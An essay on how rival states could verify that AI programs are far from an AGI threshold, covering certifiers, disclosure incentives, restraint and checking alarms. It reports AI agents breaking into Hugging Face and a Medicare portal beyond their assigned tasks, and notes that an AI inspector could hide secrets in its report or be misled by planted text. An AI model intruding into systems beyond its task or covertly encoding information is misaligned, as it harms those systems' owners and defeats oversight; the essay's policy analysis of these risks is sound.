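If the two sides built verification equipment jointly, they would not have to prove every operation. Both sides could physically secure the small computing clusters that inspectors still need to rerun parts of a training run. Devices that both sides had examined could also intercept the data that AI chips exchange and check it against the declared work. Engineers could add some versions of these devices to existing data centers, but the strongest would require new hardware around the chips. Baker and colleagues listed designing these devices as an open challenge in 2025.

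Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors, an idea they call "speculative but increasingly plausible". An AI system would analyze a developer's code and commands on site, then issue a short report or just a verdict on whether the facility was creating dangerous new models. Human inspectors might remember or leak secrets, but the developer could erase the AI afterward.

Each side would distrust an AI inspector that the other had trained. A rival might train one to hide secrets in the wording of its report, though a pass-or-fail format would make this harder. A developer might plant text in its code to mislead the inspector. The inspector would also have to understand frontier research, so a government without a leading model might have to borrow its rival's.

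*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes inspection by AI as neglected but potentially very effective, provided AI becomes both more capable and safer. It expects low-tech methods to be critical if states need verification soon. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja described work on verification as early but promising, and did not expect states to adopt it without a strong reason. A certificate issued today would therefore rely mostly on people who inspect sites, interview staff and read records, so much would depend on who employs them.

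### Who should issue the certificate

| Certifier | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| International agency | Neither government controls it alone | The rival may sit on its board or have friends among its staff |
| Paired national institutes | Each government hears from its own experts | The rival's experts work close to the secrets, and either side can block a certificate |
| Neutral state | It has less reason to favor either side | It may lack experts, and both powers could pressure or hack it |
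| Jointly run laboratory | Both sides can take the equipment apart before it goes near any secrets | It would take time to build, and its staff would still have national loyalties |

Iran complained as much about whom the IAEA reports to as about who works for it. An agency inspecting AI programs could avoid part of that problem if its inspectors gave its board only their verdict, but the inspectors would still know the details.

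Paired institutes would most convince a suspicious rival, because the rival's own experts would sign the certificate. However, if both institutes must sign and each wrongly refuses 5% of the time, a harmless program will fail to get its certificate in almost 10% of months, or about once a year. If one signature is enough, the developer's own institute can approve anything.

Dividing the work among a joint laboratory, teams from both countries and a neutral state seems better than giving it all to one of them. The laboratory could build and test the equipment before any secrets are involved. The two teams could then operate it together, and the neutral state could store the developer's fingerprints, which would be almost useless to a thief. The machine would produce the verdict, and neither team could change it alone. This arrangement still depends on equipment that nobody has built, but each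 government would have to trust its rival, and any third party, with less than under the other arrangements.

### What a bare verdict reveals

Suppose a certifier confirms every month through April that a developer is more than a year from breakout, then refuses to do so in May. The rival learns nothing about where the developer works, but it now knows to within a month when breakout time fell below a year. A nervous government might treat the refusal as a signal to attack.

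The rival may not have to wait for the refusal. If a program already working at full effort has a breakout time of 15 months and stays on trend, its breakout time will drop below 12 months in about three months. Any program that keeps advancing will eventually lose its certificate, and a rival that can estimate the date may plan to attack before then.

A refusal would also affect other AI laboratories. Craig Gidney, who found Google's improved quantum circuit, explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) why the company's proof protected its secret for only two months. André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, worked out the main ideas from the team's earlier papers and published a similarly efficient circuit. Gidney adds that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, shows them it can be solved, and identifies whom to coerce for the answer. News that a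 developer could no longer certify its distance from AGI would probably have the same effects.

#### Broader bands and delayed reports

Governments could make the verdict less precise. One method of inspecting warheads similarly limits what inspectors learn by combining the warhead's signal with that of a filter whose thickness they don't know. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* finds that inspectors can still calculate an upper limit on the warhead's contents, but one or two kilograms of plutonium in the filter make that limit too high to be useful.

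An AI certificate can't be that vague, because the rival needs enough warning to respond. In the earlier example, a government needed four months after detecting a breakout to verify it, decide what to do and act. In the worst case, a program drops below the certified minimum just after a test and immediately goes all out. The time the government has to spare is then

certified minimum − time between tests − reporting delay − four months.

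| Certified minimum | Time between tests | Reporting delay | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 month | None | 7 months |
| 12 months | 1 month | 3 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 6 months | None (1 month too late) |
| 6 months | 1 month | None | 1 month |
| 24 months | 3 months | 6 months | 11 months |

Testing every three months instead of every month triples the period in which the program might have crossed the threshold. Delaying the results does less to hide that date, since the rival eventually learns which test the program failed. Delay better protects short-lived secrets, because a training run that was vulnerable in March may be over by June.

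The last row is the most attractive because its high minimum leaves room for infrequent tests and late reports. However, many harmless programs would fail to qualify, and a two-year forecast is less reliable than a one-year one. Governments could reduce the first problem by using several bands, such as more than two years, one to two years, and less than one. Each change of band would reveal another date, but the rival would see the program approaching and could start talks when the program entered the middle band.

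#### Agreed procedures for a lapse

A certificate can be missing even when a program has not advanced, because equipment broke, officials quarreled, or the developer suspected an inspector of spying. Suppose that in ten of 1,000 monthly tests the program has fallen below the certified minimum, and that 40 of the other 990 tests yield no certificate for harmless reasons. Then only ten of the 50 missing certificates, or 20%, are cause for alarm.

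The certifier could label the harmless cases "no result", but a developer that had slipped below the minimum would then have an incentive to unplug the equipment. A prompt second test with spare equipment would help more. If it clears 90% of the harmless programs and wrongly clears 10% of the others, 37 of the 50 programs pass. Only one of those 37 (about 3%) has slipped below the minimum, compared with nine of the 13 that fail again (about 69%).

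The two governments would have to agree on this procedure before the first certificate. They could fix a date for the second test, bar the developer from starting large training runs in the meantime, and treat a refusal to repeat the test as a failure. The certified minimum has to leave time for all of this, which is another reason to set it well above the rival's response time. A developer that withdrew from the scheme just before an expected refusal of a certificate should go through the same procedure, since withdrawal would otherwise be an easy way to avoid it.

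### The December 2026 cryptography disclosures

Governments have asked the public to accept a technical finding while keeping its details secret. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

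On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Each company had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

The British confirmation worked much like a certificate, because it let operators of sensitive networks start replacing their cryptography without knowing how the attack worked. But the NCSC is an ally's agency, and it learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. When asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, Whitehouse referred the questions to the NSA. The NCSC has its own expertise and reputation, so its confirmation makes Washington's claim somewhat more credible. It would be much less convincing in Beijing, which would be the main audience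 for a certificate about an American AI program.

The official advice also gave outsiders clues, because telling people which systems are still safe narrows down which ones are not. The NSA had told operators who could not yet switch to newer cryptography to use the strongest approved older methods, including those on a list from 2015. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, reasoned that the methods on the list must be safe for now, and that the weakness probably affects a common form of elliptic curve cryptography that the NSA dropped in 2015. Nobody has officially confirmed this.

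Foreign governments also learned from the disclosure that two American companies had unreleased models that could find such weaknesses. That might lead them to believe those companies are closer to a dangerous threshold than they had thought, even though the announcement was meant to protect networks.

If the attack is practical, the American companies could have convinced Beijing that it works without revealing the method. Chinese cryptographers could have created a new key for an affected algorithm, kept the private half secret and challenged the companies to recover it. The companies would have had to name the algorithm, but not explain the attack. A developer can't prove in this way that its AI is far from the threshold, because it could fail any challenge on purpose.

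## Why leaders and laggards disclose differently

A certificate can reassure a rival only if the developer is willing to seek one, and that depends partly on its place in the race. The leader, meaning the state closest to the threshold, could provoke the attack it fears by proving that its program is six months away. A laggard can calm its rivals by proving that it is years away, but this also exposes its weakness. Washington might concede a lot for a joint pause if it believed that China was three months behind, but if it learned that the gap was three years, it could offer much less, and Beijing might have to accept.

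Both leading and lagging states want a possible saboteur to think they are far from the AGI threshold, but want investors, allies and negotiating partners to think they are close. They can't easily tell these audiences different things in public. In the Perry World House collection, Mueller advises a leading state with a nervous rival not to oversell the military potential of AGI. He concedes that the US government has little influence on this messaging compared with AI companies courting investors.

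### When silence implies that a program is near

A rival may also learn something from a developer's refusal to disclose. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagines a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misstate them. If disclosure is free and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer assumes the worst about whatever the salesman leaves out, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. Sanford Grossman made a similar argument the same year, and economists call the process unravelling.

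Suppose AI programs come in three equally common types. The chance of soon crossing the threshold is 5% for a far program, 15% for a middle one and 55% for a near one. A rival that cannot tell them apart puts the chance at 25%. This is above the earlier cutoff of 20%, so the rival attacks.

| Who discloses | Who stays silent | Rival's estimate for a silent program |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Far, middle and near | 25% |
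| Far | Middle and near | 35% |
| Far and middle | Near | 55% |

The developer of a program far from the AGI threshold discloses first, because a 5% estimate protects it. Silence then looks worse for the rest, so the developer of a program at a middle distance also discloses, and a 15% estimate still keeps it safe. Only the developers of programs near the threshold stay silent, so the rival can identify those programs without any disclosure.

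Unravelling does not necessarily help the states that might be attacked. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which an attacker does not know whether a defender is strong or weak. The attacker's expected payoff is 1.5 from a minor attack, 1 from no attack and 0.5 from a major attack, so it makes a minor attack, and the defender gets 2 whether it is strong or weak. If the defender then acquires an AI system that can prove its type, a strong defender proves its strength, avoids attack and gets 3. The attacker now takes silence as a sign of weakness and responds with a major attack, and the weak defender loses more than the strong one gains. Before knowing its type, a defender would prefer to commit to silence, but would have a reason to break that commitment if it turned out to be strong.

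### Why the unravelling stops

Disclosing details of an AI program usually makes it easier to attack. In the earlier example, detail that made an attack more effective lowered the cutoff from 20% to about 11%. Far programs, at 5%, can still disclose safely. A middle program, at 15%, would face a well-aimed attack if it disclosed, so its developer prefers to stay silent and face a poorly aimed one. If the evidence also cut the attack's cost from 10 to 3, the cutoff would fall to about 3%. Even the far programs would then stay silent, and the rival's estimate would remain at 25%.

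Doubtful verification has a similar effect. If half of the far and middle programs lack records that a rival would believe, those programs cannot disclose even if they want to. Half of the silent programs are then near, so the estimate for a silent program is about 33% instead of 55%. If four in five lack such records, it is 27%, barely above the starting estimate. In that case, most of the programs hit by a government that attacked every silent program would be silent only because they lacked credible records.

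People also draw weaker conclusions from silence than the theory predicts. In a simple experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, senders disclosed favorable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not skeptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. Governments rarely get such feedback about secret programs. They may also be too suspicious, as Washington was when it took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as a sign of hidden weapons.

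Uncertainty about the audience can also discourage disclosure. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018), Philip Bond and Yao Zeng consider a risk-averse sender that does not know what its audience wants. A company might not know, for example, whether an investor or a tax authority will act on its disclosure. Extreme news would greatly please one and upset the other, so companies with extreme news stay silent and those with middling news disclose. Bond and Zeng cite evidence that mid-ranked business schools disclose their rankings most often and top schools least often.

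An AI developer could be in the same position. Proof that its program is near the threshold would please its allies and alarm its rivals, while proof that it is far away would disappoint its allies and reassure its rivals. If developers don't know which reaction will matter more, those nearest the threshold and those furthest from it may both stay silent, so a silent program could be either the most dangerous or the least.

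#### Why advanced laboratories warn less often

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found a dangerous capability. A warning would help others defend against it, but a competitor might infer that the laboratory is advanced and speed up its own research. An advanced laboratory would lose more if this happened, because it has a bigger lead.

In an illustrative case, 60 of the 100 laboratories that find such a capability are advanced. The competitor gains by speeding up only if at least half of the warnings come from advanced laboratories. If it sped up after every warning, the advanced laboratories would stop warning, and speeding up would no longer be worthwhile. In equilibrium, six of the 60 advanced laboratories and six of the other 40 issue warnings, and the competitor speeds up after half of the warnings.

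If a government then rewards warnings, raising the benefit of issuing one by half, nine laboratories of each kind warn, and the competitor speeds up after three quarters of the warnings. It now speeds up between 13 and 14 times, up from six. Advanced laboratories still issue half of the warnings, so an official who monitored only that share would not notice that the race had intensified.

Ding's competitor responds with research instead of sabotage, but a state that fears sabotage has at least as much reason to stay silent. The main real example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access and helped defenders fix the flaws, while OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding notes that no one can tell from public records whether the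 announcement changed OpenAI's plans. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, is better evidence that news of progress can spur a competitor. OpenAI reported starting that work within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

### When the leader might attack

A laggard also has to worry about the leader, because Burdette and Demelash found that a state with AGI might attack to keep its monopoly. A laggard three years behind can safely say so, but one three months behind a state with AGI has a strong reason to hide its progress. A laggard may also have more to lose by identifying its facilities. Mueller thinks the American AI industry is already hard to attack effectively because of its size and diversity. A smaller program has fewer sites, so losing any one would set it back further.

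News about the gap between the leader and the laggard can affect them in opposite ways. A narrow gap may calm the laggard but tempt the leader to attack while it can. A wide gap lets the leader relax but may cause the laggard to panic. Evidence about one program's distance from the threshold therefore cannot reassure both governments. The leader would also have to show that it will tolerate a second AGI program, and the laggard would have to show that it would accept the same limits as the leader once it caught up.

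China may not want to attack a leading American program. Mueller suggests that it might be a "fast follower", content to let the Americans reach AGI first because it expects to make better use of the technology. Sabotage would then be counterproductive, and China's priority would be stealing American research. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private laboratory or use it effectively. If either is true, L is low in Beijing's calculation, and news that the United States is close to AGI would cause less alarm than MAIM's advocates expect. But a follower that closes the gap quickly could still alarm a leader that wants to keep its monopoly.

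### American and Chinese programs in 2026

China and the United States already disclose different things. Leading Chinese developers publish many of their models, so American experts can download and test those, but not any that the developers hold back. American companies sometimes announce a powerful model without releasing it publicly, so the Chinese government knows about the model but cannot test it. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI did it with the model behind its mathematics manuscripts.

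Spying may partly make up for this. In 2025, Arnold judged that China could spy more easily than the United States, because security at American laboratories was lax and open societies are easier to penetrate. Leading Chinese firms have close ties to the government and must assist it when asked. If he is right, silence protects a Chinese program more than an American one, and an American developer gives away less by disclosing something Chinese intelligence probably already knows. Arnold also saw signs that American security was improving, which would narrow this difference.

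American developers also have more computing power. The simplest disclosure is a program's total computing power, which is reassuring if it is low. A high total is alarming even if it is accurate, so an American developer would have to show what its chips are doing. If monitoring left 5% of each program's computing unexplained, that would be the work of 5,000 chips in a program with 100,000, but 50,000 chips in a program with a million, which might be enough for a serious hidden project.

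It is also less clear who can speak for the American program. Delaney considers it somewhat accurate to treat China as a single decision-maker, whereas many private companies make the key decisions in the United States. Foreign governments may not believe that these companies are separate from the state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that Chinese military researchers, when assessing Google DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo, consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power. A boast by one American company could therefore undermine a reassuring statement from Washington.

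### How unequal rivals could exchange evidence

If neither state wants to disclose first, they could disclose simultaneously. Each would give its verdict to a neutral state, which would release both together or neither. This prevents one side from reading the other's verdict and then withholding its own. But a state that already knows its verdict is bad will refuse to take part, and its refusal may reveal the bad verdict. The two governments should therefore agree to the exchange while both expect their verdicts to stay good for some time. They should also plan talks for the day of the release, because one may suddenly learn that the other is close to the AGI threshold.

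A step-by-step exchange limits what either side can lose. If the two sides swap their evidence in ten equal parts and one stops, it has received at most one part more than it gave. They could start with total computing power and leave the sensitive records until last. But the parts would not be equally sensitive, so a program near the threshold could exchange the harmless ones and then find an excuse to stop. The exchange might also be too slow. At one part a month, a program with a breakout time of 15 months at the start would have only about five left by the end.

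The two sides could also agree to meet the same standard of proof while disclosing different amounts of detail. Each might have to show, with equal confidence, that its hidden work could not exceed the output of 5,000 chips. In the example above, the smaller program could meet this standard with 5% of its computing unexplained, while the larger one could leave only 0.5% unexplained and would need much closer monitoring. This seems the best basis for an exchange between the United States and China, because each fears what the other could build rather than how many inspectors it admits. The deal would be hard to defend at home, where critics could easily count the visits and call it lopsided. Releasing the disclosures simultaneously would still help, since it would stop either side from backing out at the last moment.

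If the two governments published only a joint verdict, such as "both programs are more than a year from the threshold", they could hide which side is ahead from outsiders but not from each other. A government that knows its own program is more than a year away would learn from a negative verdict that the other program is not.

A confidential exchange might be more useful. In Ding's model, the competitor speeds up much less often after a public warning when there is also a confidential channel, because advanced laboratories divide their warnings between the two channels. A private exchange between governments could similarly avoid spurring other laboratories to race, though each government would still learn about the rival it fears most.

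### States with weak programs

A private exchange between the United States and China would not reassure Russia. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lose hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Better security at American and Chinese laboratories could take away that hope, even if the two governments adopted it to keep dangerous models from terrorists.

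A third state also has to worry about both programs. Suppose Russia gives each program an 11% chance of crossing, independently of the other. Neither program alone would exceed a 20% cutoff, but the chance that at least one crosses is about 21%. Attacking both would have greater downsides than attacking one, which should raise the cutoff, but Russia would still have more reason for concern than either program alone would give it.

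The joint verdict is more useful here. Third states could learn from it that both programs are far from the threshold, without learning which one leads or where any facilities are. If one program later failed the check, outsiders would not know which, although they might then suspect both. Third states would also want to know how the winner would treat them, since they have little prospect of catching up. Russia, for example, might learn only how long it has left to act, even from perfect evidence that AGI is two years away.

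### Restraint when a program is near

Once a leader is close to the AGI threshold, it can no longer reassure anyone with honest evidence that it is far away. Patell and Guest, researchers at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examine whether the United States could instead convince rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. They call this restraint, and it would have to hold even if AI gave the United States a decisive and lasting advantage over every rival.

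In their model, a rival must choose between a preventive war and trusting an apparently restrained United States that may later turn aggressive. The rival holds off if

p ≤ c/V,

where p is the chance that the United States turns aggressive, c is the cost of war and V is the rival's loss if the United States exploits its advantage. This is the earlier decision rule with an attack that always succeeds. If c = 10 and V = 100, the rival attacks when p is above 10%.

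Uncertainty makes restraint easier to demonstrate. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy other governments. If the rival puts the chances of these at 50%, 50% and 30%, the combined chance is 7.5%, and it has no reason to attack. If it were certain of the first two, the danger would be 30%, and Washington would need to convince it that American intentions were much better than it thought. A promise of restraint might not have to last forever, because a rival that expects to catch up needs protection only until it does.

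#### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

Patell and Guest identify two main obstacles. The "power shift problem", a form of the commitment problem, is that a penalty that looks severe today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The "type shift problem" is that a restrained government may become aggressive, either because new leaders take office or because power changes the current ones.

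Spending money to show goodwill does not help, because an aggressive government would gladly pay to avoid a preventive war and get the chance to dominate everyone later. A penalty for breaking the promise can work only if it is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. If an aggressive government expects to gain 500 from domination, losing 50 in reputation will not stop it, but forfeiting assets worth 600 would. American voters might not impose even the smaller penalty if the broken promise seemed to benefit them.

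With existing institutions, the United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its AI models' specifications, and give Congress more oversight of secret weapons programs and first strikes. The wording of oversight laws would matter. A 2014 war powers bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. An AI-directed first strike might involve no troops and end much sooner. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons are close.

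Patell and Guest think that any one of these measures would probably be inadequate but that several together might be enough. Unlike proof of distance, most would reveal nothing about where a developer trains its models or when an attack would do the most damage.

#### More speculative guarantees

The proposal to keep AI infrastructure in third countries could also back a promise of restraint. The United States would use its chips there remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. This avoids a weakness of cash deposits, which an aggressive government could wait to recover before attacking. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough to deter an attack, and a state with a decisive advantage might take them back by force. To do so, it would have to strike the rival and the host at the same time, before the host could destroy the chips.

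A second idea is to build weapons that work only after an enemy attacks. Rivals would have to confirm that these made up most of the American arsenal and that Washington was not building unrestricted replacements. The United States might also fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. A simpler limit, such as disabling a missile if it enters a rival's airspace, would be harder to manipulate because it would depend only on the missile's location.

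The most drastic option would automatically disable important American assets, such as the power supply of military data centers, if sensors detected an American first strike. The 2015 Iran deal had a loosely similar mechanism, under which UN sanctions returned after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to continue relief. An automatic penalty would be harder for a dominant government to escape. It would also give an enemy a reason to fake evidence of an American strike, because a false alarm could disable American defenses without an attack.

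## Checking an alarm before acting on it

A rival can become alarmed even when a developer's certificates are in order. Suppose infrared satellite images show a large Chinese data center giving off twice as much heat as it did last week. The laboratory that uses it may have begun an all-out effort to reach the AGI threshold, or it may have launched a popular product or moved chips there from another site. An American analyst may also have misread the images. Officials in Washington put the chance of a breakout at 30%, which is above the 20% cutoff in the earlier examples, so they would attack if they had to decide at once.

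Officials usually have some time to check an alarm, and their first checks need no help from China. In November 1979, American air defense computers falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar crews, who had seen no missiles, and dismissed the alarm within minutes.

A similar check may have prevented a clash with China in spring 2026. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) summarizes a CNN report that American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because they thought it carried parts for nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation when they found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source told CNN that the "entirely false" intelligence "almost started a war".

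In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an article for The Intercept, Biddle (2026) argues that people worry too much about rogue AI and too little about how armed forces use AI. He relies on CNN's account, so the story still depends on four anonymous sources. The alarm was about a ship's cargo, but the same kind of mistake could mislead an official deciding whether to sabotage a data center. That official should count two analysts who consulted the same chatbot as one source.

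### Questions, records and inspections

If the extra heat is real, Washington can ask Beijing to explain it, request records that support the explanation, and finally send inspectors. The table shows an example of a program that passes each check. The numbers are illustrative, but the inspection takes about as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an urgent inspection.

| Check | Days since the alarm | Harmless programs that pass | Breakouts that pass | Chance of a breakout after a pass |
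|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | – | – | 30% |
| Explanation | 2 | 95% | 60% | 21% |
| Supporting records | 12 | 90% | 30% | 8% |
| Urgent inspection | 21 | 95% | 10% | 1% |

A plausible explanation is not quite enough, because most cheats could invent one. Records are harder to fake if they must match fingerprints that the developer deposited before the alarm. In this example, about 86% of harmless programs could avert an attack within two weeks without letting anyone into the data center.

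The officials should not attack as soon as a program fails one check. One harmless program in 20 gives a bad first answer, perhaps because its government does not know what a private company is doing. A bad first answer raises the estimate to 77%, but the estimate falls to 53% if the program then produces good records, and to 11% if it also passes an inspection.

### Accidents that look like sabotage

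A government can also mistake an accident for an attack, and MAIM makes this easier because it includes covert sabotage. A training run spoiled by a rival may look much like one spoiled by a faulty chip, so a laboratory that expects sabotage may blame a rival for an ordinary failure.

AI agents can also do damage that nobody ordered. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* dates the intrusion to July 9–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 and blamed autonomous AI agents, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026). But the company did not yet know whose agents they were, as Secure Blink's *Hugging Face did not know at the time of its own disclosure* reports. OpenAI took responsibility on July 21, 12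 days after the intrusion began.

Early accounts blamed one or two agents for the attack on Hugging Face. METR (2026) then investigated, with staff working at OpenAI for a total of six days. In its report, published on August 26, METR found that roughly 700 agents had carried out the attack (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

If the victim had been a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might have spent those 12 days investigating an attack from an American company's systems. Washington might have truthfully denied any part in it before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Suspicious Chinese officials could easily have taken the denial for a lie. They might also have doubted the admission, because a government that had ordered sabotage could conveniently blame a runaway agent. An outside investigation would help, but METR's report came five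 weeks after OpenAI's admission.

Australia waited much longer to hear about a breach of its own. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released. On June 19, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review covering billions of agent runs, but did not notify Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until September 10. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

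OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach three months after it happened and nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the incident in a speech to the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late notice, as Hollingworth reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026).

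If Australian analysts had discovered the breach in July, they might have had to guess who was behind it. A hotline between Washington and Canberra would not have helped unless OpenAI had told the American government. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for the first 54 days, and it then took another 29 days to send the email.

Some incidents would leave much less time to check an alarm. In September 2026, a group of American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that either government might then have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. The experts' proposals include a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, human control over consequential cyberattacks, and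 redlines around nuclear systems, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. The redlines matter most in such incidents, because nobody can complete an inspection in minutes.

### The record of hotlines, notices and urgent inspections

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one message from Khrushchev. The two governments set up a hotline the next year. In June 1967, Israel attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during its war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading to the area to investigate, which made it less likely that Soviet leaders would think the United States was joining the war. But a hotline works only if the other side answers, and Beijing declined a call from the American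 defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

A 1971 agreement required Washington and Moscow to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The same duty applied if missile warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, and this created such a risk. Either side could request information about other unexplained nuclear incidents, but the agreement set no deadline for an answer and provided no way to check one.

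Later agreements made notices routine. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union opened nuclear risk reduction centers, where staff on duty around the clock exchange messages in fixed formats. Under an agreement from the same year, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would continue to give these notices. The notices take little effort to provide, and the other side can check them by radar.

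A notice can still fail to reach the people who need it. Norway told Russia weeks in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket in January 1995, but the Russian radar crews never heard about it. The launch set off an alarm that reached President Boris Yeltsin. OpenAI's email to Services Australia also went to the wrong people, though with much less at stake.

The Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures, gives European states a formal right to ask one another about unusual military activity and requires an answer within 48 hours. In February 2022, Ukraine used this procedure to ask about Russian troops near its border. Russia did not answer in time and invaded less than two weeks later. The procedure could not stop a government that had decided on war, but Russia's silence gave Ukraine's partners another reason to take the threat seriously.

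The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further, because any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member state. The treaty's executive council can block the request within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. It must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival, and they then have up to 84 hours to work. The whole process, from notice to the end of the inspection, can take about eight and a half days. The state can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms the inspectors see.

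No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection in almost three decades. A request is a public accusation, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and a country that hid its violation well looks innocent. New START gave the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each per year, and they carried them out routinely for years. A yearly quota would suit AI better, since a government could use one of its inspections without accusing anyone.

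### Notices and questions for AI

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 most resembles the 1971 agreement. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the channel includes no verification or enforcement. She recommends judging it as a confidence-building measure (a voluntary step to reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate) rather than as arms control. Even as a confidence-building measure, it needs a duty officer on each side and agreement on which incidents to report.

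*Notice of incidents* has to begin with the companies. A law could require a developer to tell its own government within 24 hours of finding that one of its agents had entered a foreign system, and the government could then warn its counterpart. Such a law would have eliminated most of the 29 days OpenAI took to report the Medicare breach after recording it. Shortening the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach would take better monitoring of agents.

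A channel between two countries would also not have helped Australia. On November 30, 2026, the British Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents. Australia, China and the United States all belong to the G20, so the compact could include countries that have no private line to Washington or Beijing. However, Britain would have to persuade Trump, who opposes global AI rules. G20 agreements are also not normally legally binding, so the compact would work only if governments passed their own reporting laws.

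*Notice of large training runs* would resemble notice of missile tests. If the Chinese laboratory had announced a large run for that month, the extra heat would have caused less alarm. But a missile test takes less than an hour, while a large training run can last for months, so a saboteur could use the notice to plan an attack during the run. A developer could reduce this risk by giving the month and approximate size of the run but not the site. A developer might also disguise a breakout by announcing it as an ordinary run, so the notice would mainly be useful as a statement for inspectors to check later.

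*A right to ask urgent questions* would be the easiest measure to introduce. The Vienna Document's 48-hour deadline for replies seems reasonable, as long as the two sides agree in advance on what they may ask. Otherwise, either could use an alarm as an excuse to gather intelligence. Governments should also accept "we don't know yet" as a first answer if it comes with a date for a fuller one. A government that has to answer at once may deny responsibility for something one of its companies has done.

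### When a pause helps a cheat

Waiting for answers can be dangerous if the program is breaking out. Suppose a check takes three weeks, and 90% of harmless programs pass it but only 10% of breakouts do. As before, a crossing causes a loss of 100, an attack causes a loss of 10, and the attack's chance of success (s) is 0.5. If the chance of a breakout is 30%, attacking at once has an expected loss of 25.

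If the government waits and attacks only a program that fails, its expected loss is

3 + 3.4 + 27(1 − s).

The 3 is the loss from breakouts that pass the check, the 3.4 is the loss from attacking programs that fail it, and the last term is the loss from breakouts that survive an attack. If s is still 0.5, the total is 19.9, so waiting is better. But the developer may use the three weeks to finish its work or copy its model to other sites. If that cuts s below about 0.31, the government would have done better to attack at once.

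Whether a government has time to check an alarm depends mostly on breakout time. In the earlier example, a program that needed 15 months left the government plenty of time for a three-week check. If breakout took only five months, the government would have no time to spare even without the check, and any delay might let a cheating program finish.

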